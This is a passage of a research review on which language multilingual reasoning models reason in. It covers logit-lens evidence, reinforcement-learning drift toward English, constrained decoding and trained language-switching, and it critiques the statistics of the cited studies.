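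GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so selection acts on whole responses. The opening words also influence the language of the rest. A model can therefore change the language of a trace most easily at the start. The collapsed traces in Park and colleagues' runs were in English throughout, which fits this explanation better than it fits occasional failures of conversion.

*Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* reports how the reasoning language shifted while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a variant of GRPO. With no constraint on language, 47% of the reasoning was in English and 42% in Chinese during the first pass through the training data. By the second pass, 83% was in English. Such a fast shift fits the selection account, because the push toward the more accurate language is strongest when the responses are evenly split.

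The English reasoning still contained terms and names from the question's language. A failing conversion would produce the opposite, with English nouns in the grammar of the question's language. But copying words from the question may be a separate process, so this is only weak evidence against the internal language surfacing in the written reasoning.

Most studies measure language too coarsely to test these predictions. Wang and colleagues study language mixing line by line, and they class a line as unknown when the software's confidence is below 0.5. These lines usually mix several languages or consist mostly of symbols, so the lines that could show where in a sentence a switch occurs are the most likely to be left out.

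### Latin script inside the distilled R1 models

Wang and colleagues also present the most direct evidence that written reasoning mirrors hidden states. They applied the logit lens to the 14-, 32- and 70-billion-parameter distillations of R1 as they solved knights-and-knaves puzzles, whose difficulty was varied by using two to eight characters. At each layer, the researchers recorded the script of the lens's top-ranked token and averaged over the puzzles. They recorded scripts rather than languages because some tokens belong to several languages.

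On Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated the hidden layers of the 70B model at all three of the levels they plot, with two, five and eight characters. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles became harder, Latin script became more common and Devanagari less common, both in the hidden layers and in the written traces. The researchers then calculated the correlation between a script's share in the hidden layers and its share in the traces across the difficulty levels:

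| Puzzles | Script | 70B (Llama) | 32B (Qwen) | 14B (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 0.74 | 0.996 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | Latin | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Hindi | Latin | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that language mixing reflects the models' internal processing, and that the models switch to Latin script because of an internal preference for it.

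Each correlation rests on only seven points, one per difficulty level. With so few points, a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.98, and the two lowest correlations fall just short of the usual 5% significance threshold of about 0.75. Correlation also measures only whether two quantities change together, not whether they are similar in size. If the Latin share rose in even steps from 90% to 93% in the layers and from 10% to 70% in the traces, the correlation would be 1. Anything else that changes steadily with difficulty, such as trace length, could produce similar correlations.

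A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues don't state at which token positions they applied the lens. Suppose they applied it throughout the trace, and that a share $x$ of the trace was already in English. At those positions the model is about to write an English word, so the lens will usually show Latin script, whatever language the model prefers internally. Let $q$ be the share of Latin script at the remaining positions, where the model is about to write Hindi. If the English positions always decode as Latin, the total Latin share at that layer is

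$$L = x + (1-x)\,q = q + (1-q)\,x$$

This is a straight line in $x$, so the Latin shares in the layers and in the trace would be perfectly correlated even if $q$ were the same at every level of difficulty. This holds even if $q$ were 0, meaning the model had no internal preference for Latin script. If $q$ were 0.8 and the English share of the trace rose from 20% to 60%, the Latin share in the layer would rise from 84% to 92%, even though the model handled Hindi the same way.

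The informative quantity is therefore $q$, which seems to be high in the 70B model. Devanagari appeared in the final layers, so the model was about to write Hindi at some positions, but little Devanagari appeared in earlier layers. This extends Wendler and colleagues' result for Llama-2 to a reasoning model, but it doesn't show that $q$ rises with difficulty, which the claim about mixing requires. If Wang and colleagues instead applied the lens only at the end of the prompt, their results describe the choice of the first word, not the reasoning that follows.

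Script is also an imperfect substitute for language. The 32B model's traces on Arabic puzzles contain Spanish as well as English, and both count as Latin. Persian passages in the 70B model's traces count as Arabic because Persian uses the Arabic script. The method also counts the top-ranked token however improbable it is. Model vocabularies usually contain many more Latin tokens than Devanagari ones, so a layer that the lens can't decode will probably register as Latin. Wendler and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking the probability of the correct word.

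Wang and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, so they can't show that the middle layers determine the language of the trace. They also compared the distilled models with their backbones only on their written output. An internal preference for Latin script could explain why the distilled models mixed more only if distillation strengthened the preference or weakened the conversion. If the backbone's middle layers favour Latin script just as much, as the results for other Llama models suggest, the preference alone doesn't explain the difference.

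The three models are distillations, so the study doesn't observe reinforcement learning directly. The English and Chinese examples they learned from may also explain their traces better than a preference for Latin script does. Such a preference should pull the models toward English even on Chinese puzzles, but they reason mostly in Chinese there.

### Answers computed before the trace ends

If a trace merely displays a computation that has already happened, a model should often be able to give the answer before the trace reaches it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* tests this on the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter R1 distillations based on Qwen. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems in 11 languages and inserted an opening phrase to make them reason in the language of the question. They then cut each trace off after a given share of its sentences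 and prompted the model to answer immediately.

Let $a(r)$ be the accuracy when a model has seen a share $r$ of its trace, and $g(r)$ the proportion of its correct answers that already appear in the visible part. The researchers define a latent reasoning score:

$$\mathrm{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

The score counts correct answers that the model can't have copied from the trace. If a model answers 60% of the problems correctly after seeing 30% of its trace, and a quarter of those answers already appear in that part of the trace, the 30% point contributes 0.45.

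On MGSM, a set of grade-school math problems, the models often got about 20% of the answers right in languages such as English, French and Chinese without writing any reasoning. The 32B model had a latent reasoning score of 0.53 in English, 0.45 in Chinese and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On translated AIME competition problems, no distilled model scored above 0.06 in any language.

Some of the early answers come from memory. When the researchers changed one number in each MGSM problem that the 32B model had solved without a reasoning trace, the model still gave the old answer 27% to 47% of the time, depending on the language. These figures slightly overstate memorization, because about 10% of the altered problems had the same answer as before.

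On easy problems, then, a trace is partly a record of what the model has already worked out, and its language may matter little. On hard problems, the model depends on what it has written, because each sentence becomes input for the next. This fits the GRPO experiments, in which reasoning in English helped much more with competition problems than with grade-school ones. It also limits the surfacing account, because a trace that the model needs to find the answer does more than display its internal state.

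The researchers then asked whether the internal process is the same across languages. They used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The answers are numbers, which look the same in every language, so there was no translation to choose. Within each model, the curves were very similar across the 11 languages. This suggests that the model goes through similar steps whatever the language of the trace, but we can't tell from a number whether those steps are in English.

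The researchers compared hidden states directly by calculating the cosine similarity between the state at the last token of each shortened trace and the state at the same point of the English trace for the same problem. Languages with plenty of training text, including Chinese and Russian, were more similar to English than Japanese or Telugu was. German remained close to English even on problems the model got wrong. Thai was closer to English on problems the model solved, while Swahili was less similar to English in both cases.

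The researchers conclude that reasoning converges toward an English-centred pathway. But a shared space without a centre could produce the same ranking if the model represents its best-trained languages most alike. The researchers compared each language's similarity to English with its average similarity to the other languages, but that average includes languages with little training text. German's average could therefore be lower than its similarity to English even if English had no special role. Comparing German's similarity to English with its similarity to French would be a fairer test. The researchers also note that linguistic relatedness may explain part of the pattern.

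### The geometry of reasoning in different languages

Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, compared hidden states over whole traces. They gave Qwen3-8B questions in English and used a translated opening phrase to make it reason in English or in one of 14 other languages. For each language $\ell$ and layer $j$, they averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of each trace and then over all the traces. They measured the distance from English as

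$$d_j(\ell, \text{en}) = 1 - \cos\left(h_j^{(\ell)}, h_j^{(\text{en})}\right)$$

The languages occupied separate regions in every layer that Xu and Zhang examined, including the middle ones. Chinese, French, Spanish and German lay closer to English than Hebrew, Bulgarian and Tagalog did.

If the model reasoned internally in English and translated only at the end, its middle-layer states would hardly depend on the language of the trace. The result therefore counts against a strict version of the surfacing account. It doesn't show that the reasoning itself differs between languages. Suppose that each state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, as in Dumas and colleagues' averaging experiment. Averaging over the $n$ tokens of a trace gives

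$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_{c_i} + z_\ell\right) = \bar{z}_c + z_\ell$$

The questions are the same for every language, so the traces should involve similar concepts and $\bar{z}_c$ should barely change from one language to another. The distances then mostly reflect $z_\ell$, so the languages would separate even if each step of the reasoning were identical.

Another of Xu and Zhang's experiments suggests that the language a model writes its reasoning in affects the reasoning itself. They asked the model open-ended questions and had it reason in one of the 15 languages, then answer in English. For each question and reasoning language, they collected 15 answers and counted how many were meaningfully different. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct, or about four out of 15. The average for the other languages was 36.0%. Hebrew had 41.3%, or about six out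 of 15, while Chinese was close to English at 29.0%.

Answers were more varied in languages more distant from English, but their quality barely changed. If every trace were a translation of the same internal English reasoning, the language of the trace should have little effect on how much the final answers vary. However, a weaker command of Hebrew may also add randomness, so the variety doesn't prove that the model reasons differently in Hebrew.

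### Chinese text after random noise

A trace can also change language without any training. *NoisyCoconut* (Jerge and Evans, 2026) estimates a model's confidence by adding random noise to its hidden states, generating several answers and checking whether they agree. At some noise levels, models given English prompts alternated between English and other languages, such as Chinese, in their reasoning.

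The published example is a word problem about popcorn, in which the number of kernels that pop falls by half in the last 20 seconds. The English response takes half of 60 instead of half of 120 and gives the answer 247. The other response reasons in Chinese from its first line, with almost no English, and reaches the correct answer, 285. The language therefore changed at the start, not in the middle of a sentence.

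The noise contained no Chinese, so the Chinese must have come from the model. Random noise can be enough to make a Chinese token the most probable one, and the text already written then keeps the model in Chinese. Selection needs such chance switches to act on. They are harder to explain as an English internal language surfacing, since they replace English with Chinese. The method also feeds hidden states back into the model as if they were input, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

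Jerge and Evans report that responses which switched languages were sometimes correct where English ones failed. They did not count how often this happened, name the model in the example, or investigate the effect further. A single pair of responses can't show that Chinese caused the correct answer, because another noisy run in English might also have produced it.

### Comparing hidden states before and after training

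The most useful evidence would come from comparing the latent language in one model's hidden states before and after reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. No published study seems to have done this, although one could easily be missed among the many recent papers on multilingual reasoning.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* includes a comparison with a similar design. It cuts short the traces of three 32B models built from the same base: Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the R1 distillation, and Nemotron-32B, which the paper describes as trained with reinforcement learning. In English, their latent reasoning scores on MGSM were 0.57, 0.53 and 0.11, respectively. Nemotron-32B scored low because it often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its trace and then kept checking it. The paper doesn't compare the three models' hidden states.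 Its description of Nemotron-32B's training may also be wrong, because the work it cites for that model is about building models with a dataset of mathematical reasoning.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* does compare hidden states, but it studies training that rewarded Japanese. It covers Qwen3-8B, a version from the Swallow family with further pretraining on Japanese, and a third model that the researcher trained from the Swallow version using supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with a reward that favoured Japanese reasoning. The researcher applied the logit lens at the first token of the trace, using 50 problems from each of three test sets and 30 from AIME.

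On graduate-level science questions in English, the Swallow model and the model trained from it had similar curves until the last few layers, where the Swallow model moved toward English tokens and the newly trained model toward non-English ones. In the formula above, training mainly changed $c$, the correction in the later layers, and left $a$ largely unchanged. Training can therefore change the language of a trace without much change in the middle layers, as the surfacing account requires, though here it added a conversion to Japanese instead of removing one.

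The researcher concludes instead that the change is more than a surface effect. On inspection, the new model's decoded tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers onward, while the other two models showed many Chinese tokens. The curves can't confirm this because they only separate English from non-English tokens.

Measuring at the first token also makes the result hard to interpret. On 99.6% of the science questions, the newly trained model began its reasoning by asking, in a stock sentence, whether it was permitted to solve the problem. The researcher suspects that this came from a reward that required at least ten tokens of reasoning, which the sentence easily supplied. The lens therefore captured the model's state before a stock phrase rather than before a step of reasoning.

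The same study also tested GRPO on Qwen3-8B without the Japanese pretraining, using the same supervised start and the same reward for reasoning in Japanese. After 4,000 steps, 6 of 192 traces contained Japanese, and the count was the same after 15,000 steps. Japanese appeared only when the task asked for Japanese output. The Swallow version, which had the Japanese pretraining, reached 100% Japanese reasoning within a few hundred steps. Pretraining may therefore matter mostly because it determines which languages GRPO can select.

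A direct test could compare checkpoints from before and after a model's reasoning collapsed into English, as happened when Park and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Ukrainian problems. Researchers would give both checkpoints the same Ukrainian trace and apply the lens at the positions where the next word is Ukrainian. Because the text would be identical for both checkpoints, English already written in a trace could not distort the comparison. *OpenSeal* applied the lens across pretraining checkpoints, which shows that such a comparison is practical.

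Researchers could also combine the early layers of the trained model with the last layers of the untrained one. If the combined model went back to reasoning in Ukrainian, training would have worked mainly by weakening the conversion, consistent with the surfacing account. If it kept reasoning in English, the change would be in the earlier layers.

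## What happens when the reasoning language is forced

Under the selection account, reasoning drifts into English because English traces reach the right answer more often. Traces that a model writes freely are a poor test of this, because the model may switch to English mainly on the problems it finds hardest, which would lower the accuracy of its English traces. Researchers get a fairer comparison by forcing the model to solve the same problems in each language. If a model reasons best in its dominant languages, its accuracy should rise when its trace is forced into one of them and fall when its trace is forced out.

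### Blocking scripts during generation

The strictest way to force a language is constrained decoding. The model scores every token in its vocabulary as usual, but the software discards all tokens outside an allowed set $A$ before the softmax. The probability of an allowed token $t$ with score $s_t$ becomes

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{v \in A} e^{s_v}}$$

and every other token has probability 0. The allowed tokens keep their odds relative to one another. Suppose that at the start of a trace on a Hindi question, a model gives 98% of the probability to Hindi tokens, 1.5% to "Okay" and 0.5% to its Chinese equivalent, 好. If the software blocks the Hindi tokens, "Okay" rises to 75% and 好 to 25%. The model then continues from an opening that it would almost never have chosen. Unlike DeepSeek's language-consistency reward, the method leaves the model's weights unchanged.

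Wang and colleagues used it on the three distilled R1 models whose hidden layers they had examined, with the same knights-and-knaves puzzles. They blocked scripts instead of languages, for the same reason as in their logit-lens analysis. The constraint applied only to the trace, not the final answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Question language | No constraint | Own script only | Latin only | Han (Chinese) only | Latin and Han |
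|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 57 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 45 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 | 71 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 | 66 |

For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions, Latin-only reasoning raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and language, by 7 to 38 points. Han-only reasoning raised it in five, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. Forcing the wrong script lowered accuracy in the languages in which the models were already strong. Accuracy fell by 26 points on English questions and 19 on French questions with Han-only reasoning, and by 10 points on Chinese questions with Latin-only reasoning.

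The paper gives the largest relative gain as 110% in its introduction and 115% in its results. The 115% comes from the 70B model on Hindi questions, where Latin-only reasoning raised accuracy from 33% to 71%, or 38 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain the 110%, but it matches the same model's rise from 31% to 65%, or 34 points, on Japanese questions when both Latin and Han were allowed.

Allowing both scripts gave no extra benefit on average. On Japanese questions, allowing both was 8 points worse than allowing only Latin, so the models didn't always pick the better script.

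### How much of the gain comes from the language

Some of the Hindi gain may come from more traces reaching an answer. Without a constraint, the 70B model gave no final answer to about a quarter of the Hindi puzzles, and Wang and colleagues counted these as wrong. But if it had answered those puzzles as accurately as the others, its accuracy would have risen only from 33% to about 45%, well short of 71%.

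The results are harder to explain for runs that allowed the question's own script as well as Latin and Han. These three scripts cover the languages that Wang and colleagues describe in the traces on Arabic questions, so the constraint should have changed little. The 70B model's accuracy on those questions was 33% with the constraint and 34% without it, but the 32B model's rose from 35% to 66%. The 32B model did best on Arabic, at 81%, when the constraint allowed Arabic and Han but not Latin, although Wang and colleagues describe combinations that include the question's own script as suboptimal. Blocking scripts that a model rarely uses shouldn't nearly double its accuracy, so something other than the choice of language, perhaps the way the constraint treats symbols or the randomness of sampling, must have affected some of the scores.

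Latin-only reasoning helped on Hindi questions but not on Chinese ones, so English isn't the best reasoning language for every question. Even the 70B model, whose Llama backbone was trained mostly on English, scored 69% on Chinese questions with Han-only reasoning and 55% with Latin-only. DeepSeek had distilled it on reasoning examples in English and Chinese. The languages in which a model was trained to do long reasoning may therefore matter as much as its dominant pretraining language.

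A script constraint can't separate French from English, so the results for French don't show whether the models would do better in English. The constraint also prevents a model from quoting a question written in another script. A Latin-only trace about a Hindi puzzle can't repeat the names in the puzzle as written, which may have lowered accuracy somewhat even where the constraint helped overall.

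### Chinese-only reasoning in QwQ-32B-Preview

Li and colleagues tested whether the English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces were useful. They used constrained decoding to block English tokens outside mathematical expressions while the model solved the Chinese version of MATH-500. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points from 90.6% (p = 0.0017).

Because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, the constraint could change a trace only where the model would otherwise have written English. Without the constraint, the model wrote English on 387 of the 500 problems, so the loss of 28 problems is a drop of about 7 points on those 387.

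On a second test, Gaokao Cloze, forcing the model to reason only in Chinese gave higher accuracy than its usual mix of Chinese and English. The test consists of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's greater strength in Chinese on these problems, which probably appeared mostly in Chinese in its pretraining text. Without the constraint, the model still switched to English, a habit that usually helps.

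An advantage from using the stronger language fits these results better than a benefit from mixing. If mixing itself helped, mixed reasoning should beat reasoning in either language alone, and neither test shows that. On MATH-500, the model solved 92.6% of the problems in English, with almost no mixing, and 90.6% in Chinese, with frequent mixing. On Gaokao Cloze, Chinese alone did better than the mixture. The MATH-500 comparison is imperfect because it changes the language of the question as well as that of the trace.

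Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may itself reduce accuracy. If the model is about to write "undefined" in a Chinese sentence, it must take its next choice instead, which may be a less precise word or the start of a less suitable sentence. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this damage is small when the constraint matches the script the model already tends to use. Restricting English questions to Latin script or Chinese questions to Han lowered accuracy by about a point. But those constraints rarely block the model's first choice, while the Chinese-only constraint blocked QwQ-32B-Preview's first choice at least once on most problems. A useful control would block the model's first choice equally often without changing the language, for example by replacing some Chinese words with their next most probable Chinese alternatives.

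### A probe that decides when to switch

A ban on English removes useful switches along with harmful ones, so Li and colleagues also tested individual switches. At one position in a trace, they either blocked a switch the model was about to make or forced one it wasn't, and then let the model finish. They called a switch beneficial if the model reached the right answer only with it, harmful if the model reached the right answer only without it, and neutral if the switch made no difference.

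Of about 12,000 switches on MATH-500 problems, 80% were neutral, 10.5% were beneficial and 9.2% were harmful. The near balance between benefit and harm is a reason for caution, because changing any single word early in a long trace can send the model down a different path, sometimes turning a wrong answer into a right one and sometimes the reverse. On Gaokao Cloze, 14% were beneficial and 10% harmful. That ratio is more favourable than on MATH-500, even though banning English had helped on Gaokao Cloze and hurt on MATH-500. The two methods evidently measure different things, partly because the researchers added forced switches where the model made few of its own.

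They then trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the effect of a language switch from the model's hidden states at five layers. The probe also receives the direction of the switch, whether the model chose it, and how evenly the model is divided between English and Chinese. During generation, the probe blocks switches it predicts will be harmful and forces those it predicts will be beneficial. The model's weights and mathematical knowledge stay the same.

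| Test | Accuracy gain (points) | Probe's decision score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.62 ± 1.01 | 0.0056 ± 0.0029 |
| Gaokao Cloze | 2.92 ± 2.12 | 0.00014 ± 0.0040 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over five random splits of the problems into training and test sets. The decision score is an average over all the positions considered, with 1 added for each good intervention and 1 subtracted for each bad one. On Gaokao Cloze, the score was practically zero, so the probe's good and bad decisions cancelled out. Each Gaokao Cloze test set held about 24 problems, so a gain of 2.92 points is less than one problem. The MATH-500 gain is better supported, but it is only about 1.6 problems in 100.

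Li and colleagues point out that two thirds of the probe's interventions on Gaokao Cloze pushed the model toward English, although Chinese was the stronger language there. In one example, the probe made the model write "notation" instead of the Chinese 表达式, which matched the English word it had used just before. If the gain were solid, these interventions toward English would be good evidence that well-timed mixing helps beyond choosing the stronger language. But the results are so small that the experiment shows at most that a better switching policy might exist.

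### Asking models to reason in the user's language

Users usually can't block tokens, but they can ask a model to reason in their own language. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared two ways of doing this on a multilingual version of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One was an instruction in the prompt to think in the language of the question. The other inserted a sentence at the start of the trace, such as a German sentence announcing that the model will now think in German, and let the model continue.

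Models mostly did not follow the instruction. For 12 languages other than English, Chinese and Arabic, Qwen3-14B wrote at most 7% of its sentences in the requested language. With the inserted opening, it wrote 76% to 98% in that language. The table compares accuracy (%) when Zhao and colleagues only asked for the language and when they inserted the opening. Scores for the 12 languages are simple averages.

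| Model | 12 languages, asked | 12 languages, opening inserted | English, asked | English, opening inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 45 | 39 | 69 | 69 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58 | 53 | 76 | 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 56 | 77 | 71 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62 | 61 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59 | 61 | 81 | 80 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66 | 70 | 84 | 86 |

The English columns help separate the effect of the language from the effect of the intervention. Qwen3-14B reasoned in English with or without an inserted English opening, but inserting one lowered its accuracy by 6 points. Up to half of its 12-point loss in the other languages could therefore come from the insertion itself. This supports the objection that forcing a model can lower its accuracy regardless of the language, although the 32B and 70B models showed little sign of this.

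The losses varied widely between languages. Qwen3-14B fell from 48% to 24% in Swahili and from 42% to 20% in Yoruba, no better than guessing among four options. The 70B model improved from 51% to 62% in Bengali, although its reasoning changed from almost entirely English to 91% Bengali. It did as well or better with the inserted opening in 11 of the 15 languages that Zhao and colleagues tested.

Forcing the reasoning language seems to reduce accuracy less in larger models, but a general-knowledge test may understate the loss. Many of the questions test recall, so a model may know the answer whatever it writes in the trace. Zhao and colleagues also found, by cutting traces short and inserting errors, that larger models rely less on their traces. A model that hardly uses its trace loses little accuracy when the trace is in a weaker language. Competition mathematics depends more on the trace,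 but accuracy in many languages was too low for a useful comparison.

*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports a clearer result in mathematics. It tested the s1 models, which are versions of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on only 1,000 English reasoning traces. These models reasoned substantially better, and with fewer tokens, when forced to use languages with plenty of training text than when forced to use languages with little. The paper recommends letting such models reason in English or Chinese. Part of the difference probably comes from the fine-tuning, as with Barua and colleagues' models, because the s1 models had practised long reasoning only in English.

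When no reasoning language was forced, the s1 models usually reasoned in English while quoting phrases from the question in its original language. Given a Japanese problem about a robe that needs two rolls of blue fibre and half as much white, the model quoted the Japanese phrase for "half", worked out in English that "その" ("that") refers to the blue fibre, and reached the correct total of three rolls. The 14B version averaged 81% on MGSM's 11 languages, against 71% for the Qwen model it was based on. But it scored only about 56% in Swahili, compared with 93% in English, so reasoning in English doesn't make up for a poor understanding of the question.

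### Training with mixed reasoning

The s1 models quote the question naturally, so one might train a model to do so on purpose. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, compared three kinds of training traces for Korean questions: traces in English, traces in Korean, and traces mainly in English that kept names, quotations and key terms in Korean. Korean characters had to make up 5–20% of each mixed trace. Qwen3-32B wrote the mixed traces, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller models on the data without reinforcement learning.

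| Model and test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean culture and language | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean exams | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean culture and language | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean exams | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

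Unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, this one compares mixing languages with using each one alone. Korean-only training roughly halved accuracy in mathematics. Mixed training beat English-only training by 4.6 points on Korean culture and 8.4 points on Korean language, which is the best evidence here that mixing can help more than using the stronger language alone. When a model reasons in English, translating a Korean expression may lose meaning that quoting it would preserve.

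In mathematics, the mixture raised the score by 7.7 points in one model and lowered it by 3.1 in the other, and on the exams the differences were less than a point. Son and colleagues evaluated each of these models only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Their mixture also always uses English for the logic and Korean for the terms, so these results are weak evidence about the unplanned switches that appear after reinforcement learning.

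### Choosing the language for each question

Another approach is to let the model choose a language for each question. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *x1* that on 3–9% of MGSM problems, depending on the language, Qwen3-4B answered correctly when it reasoned in a language other than English but incorrectly when it reasoned in English. The model would probably have solved some of these problems by trying again in English, so the figure is an upper limit on what the choice of language could add.

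To exploit such cases, Ye and colleagues first taught each model to reason in any of 30 languages, using its own translations of its traces. They then had it answer each training question once in English and once in another language, kept the trace that led to the better answer, and discarded ties. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the kept traces. This training added no new facts, so any gain should come from a better choice of language or from the extra practice.

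The gains were small, and smallest for the largest model. On the MGSM mathematics benchmark, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B each improved by 1.1 points, and Qwen3-32B by 0.45. Reasoning in a language associated with a culture seemed to help more on questions about that culture's customs. On CulturalBench, a set of English questions about 45 regions, Qwen3-14B rose from 78.2% to 81.6%. Ye and colleagues argue that this advantage persists in larger models because the associated language helps a model recall cultural knowledge. But Qwen3-32B gained only 0.73 points on both CulturalBench and a benchmark about food customs, hardly more than on mathematics.

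Reinforcement learning can use several languages during training without requiring them afterwards. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by having it write five responses to each problem, one in a language of its choice and four in randomly assigned languages. Rewards depended only on the answer and the format. Across four multilingual benchmarks, this method averaged 56.6%, compared with 54.2% for GRPO trained on the same multilingual questions with English responses only. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were 38.5% and 36.8%. The gain doesn't show that the final model reasons better in other languages, because by the second pass through the training data, the responses in a language of the model's choice were mostly in English.

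Before that training, the researchers had also forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer MGSM questions in each of several languages. On average, responses in Chinese were more accurate than those in English, although no language was best for every question language. This is a problem for the selection account, because if Chinese responses earned more reward, training should have moved the unconstrained responses toward Chinese, not English. An internal preference for English could explain the shift. Or responses in English may have been more accurate on the training problems, which came from another collection.

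### Whether the cost persists in newer models

Training can reduce the performance loss from reasoning in the user's language, as *Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (2026) illustrates with three small reasoning models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A copy of each model reasoned about 70,000 mathematics questions in its preferred language, and a separate model translated the reasoning into one of seven languages, including Thai, Tamil and Vietnamese. The original model then learned to produce the translated reasoning followed by the copy's unchanged answer. An extra training term kept the original's hidden state at the end of the reasoning close to the copy's.

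On two sets of competition problems, the share answered correctly with reasoning in the requested language rose two- to threefold. This measure can rise even when accuracy falls. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly but reasons in the requested language on only a sixth of those, so it scores 10%. If training made it always use that language but lowered its accuracy to 30%, its score would triple.

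The researchers also counted correct answers regardless of the language of the trace. By that measure, Qwen3-4B improved modestly, though it still fell back to another language about 40% of the time. Accuracy fell slightly for SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-VL-8B, which the researchers attribute to the loss of their natural fallback to English. These drops were much smaller than when Barua and colleagues fine-tuned models only on English reasoning and then had them reason in other languages. A model seems to need training on long reasoning in a language before researchers can judge how well it reasons in that language.

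None of these experiments tested the leading models of 2026. The largest model that researchers forced to reason in another language had 70 billion parameters, and the newest study covers models of 3 to 8 billion. Forcing the language still lowers accuracy in these smaller models, mainly on hard mathematics and in languages with little training text, while the 32B and 70B models lost little or nothing on general knowledge. It is unknown whether frontier models still lose accuracy in Swahili or Yoruba, and outsiders can't easily find out while developers hide the raw reasoning traces.
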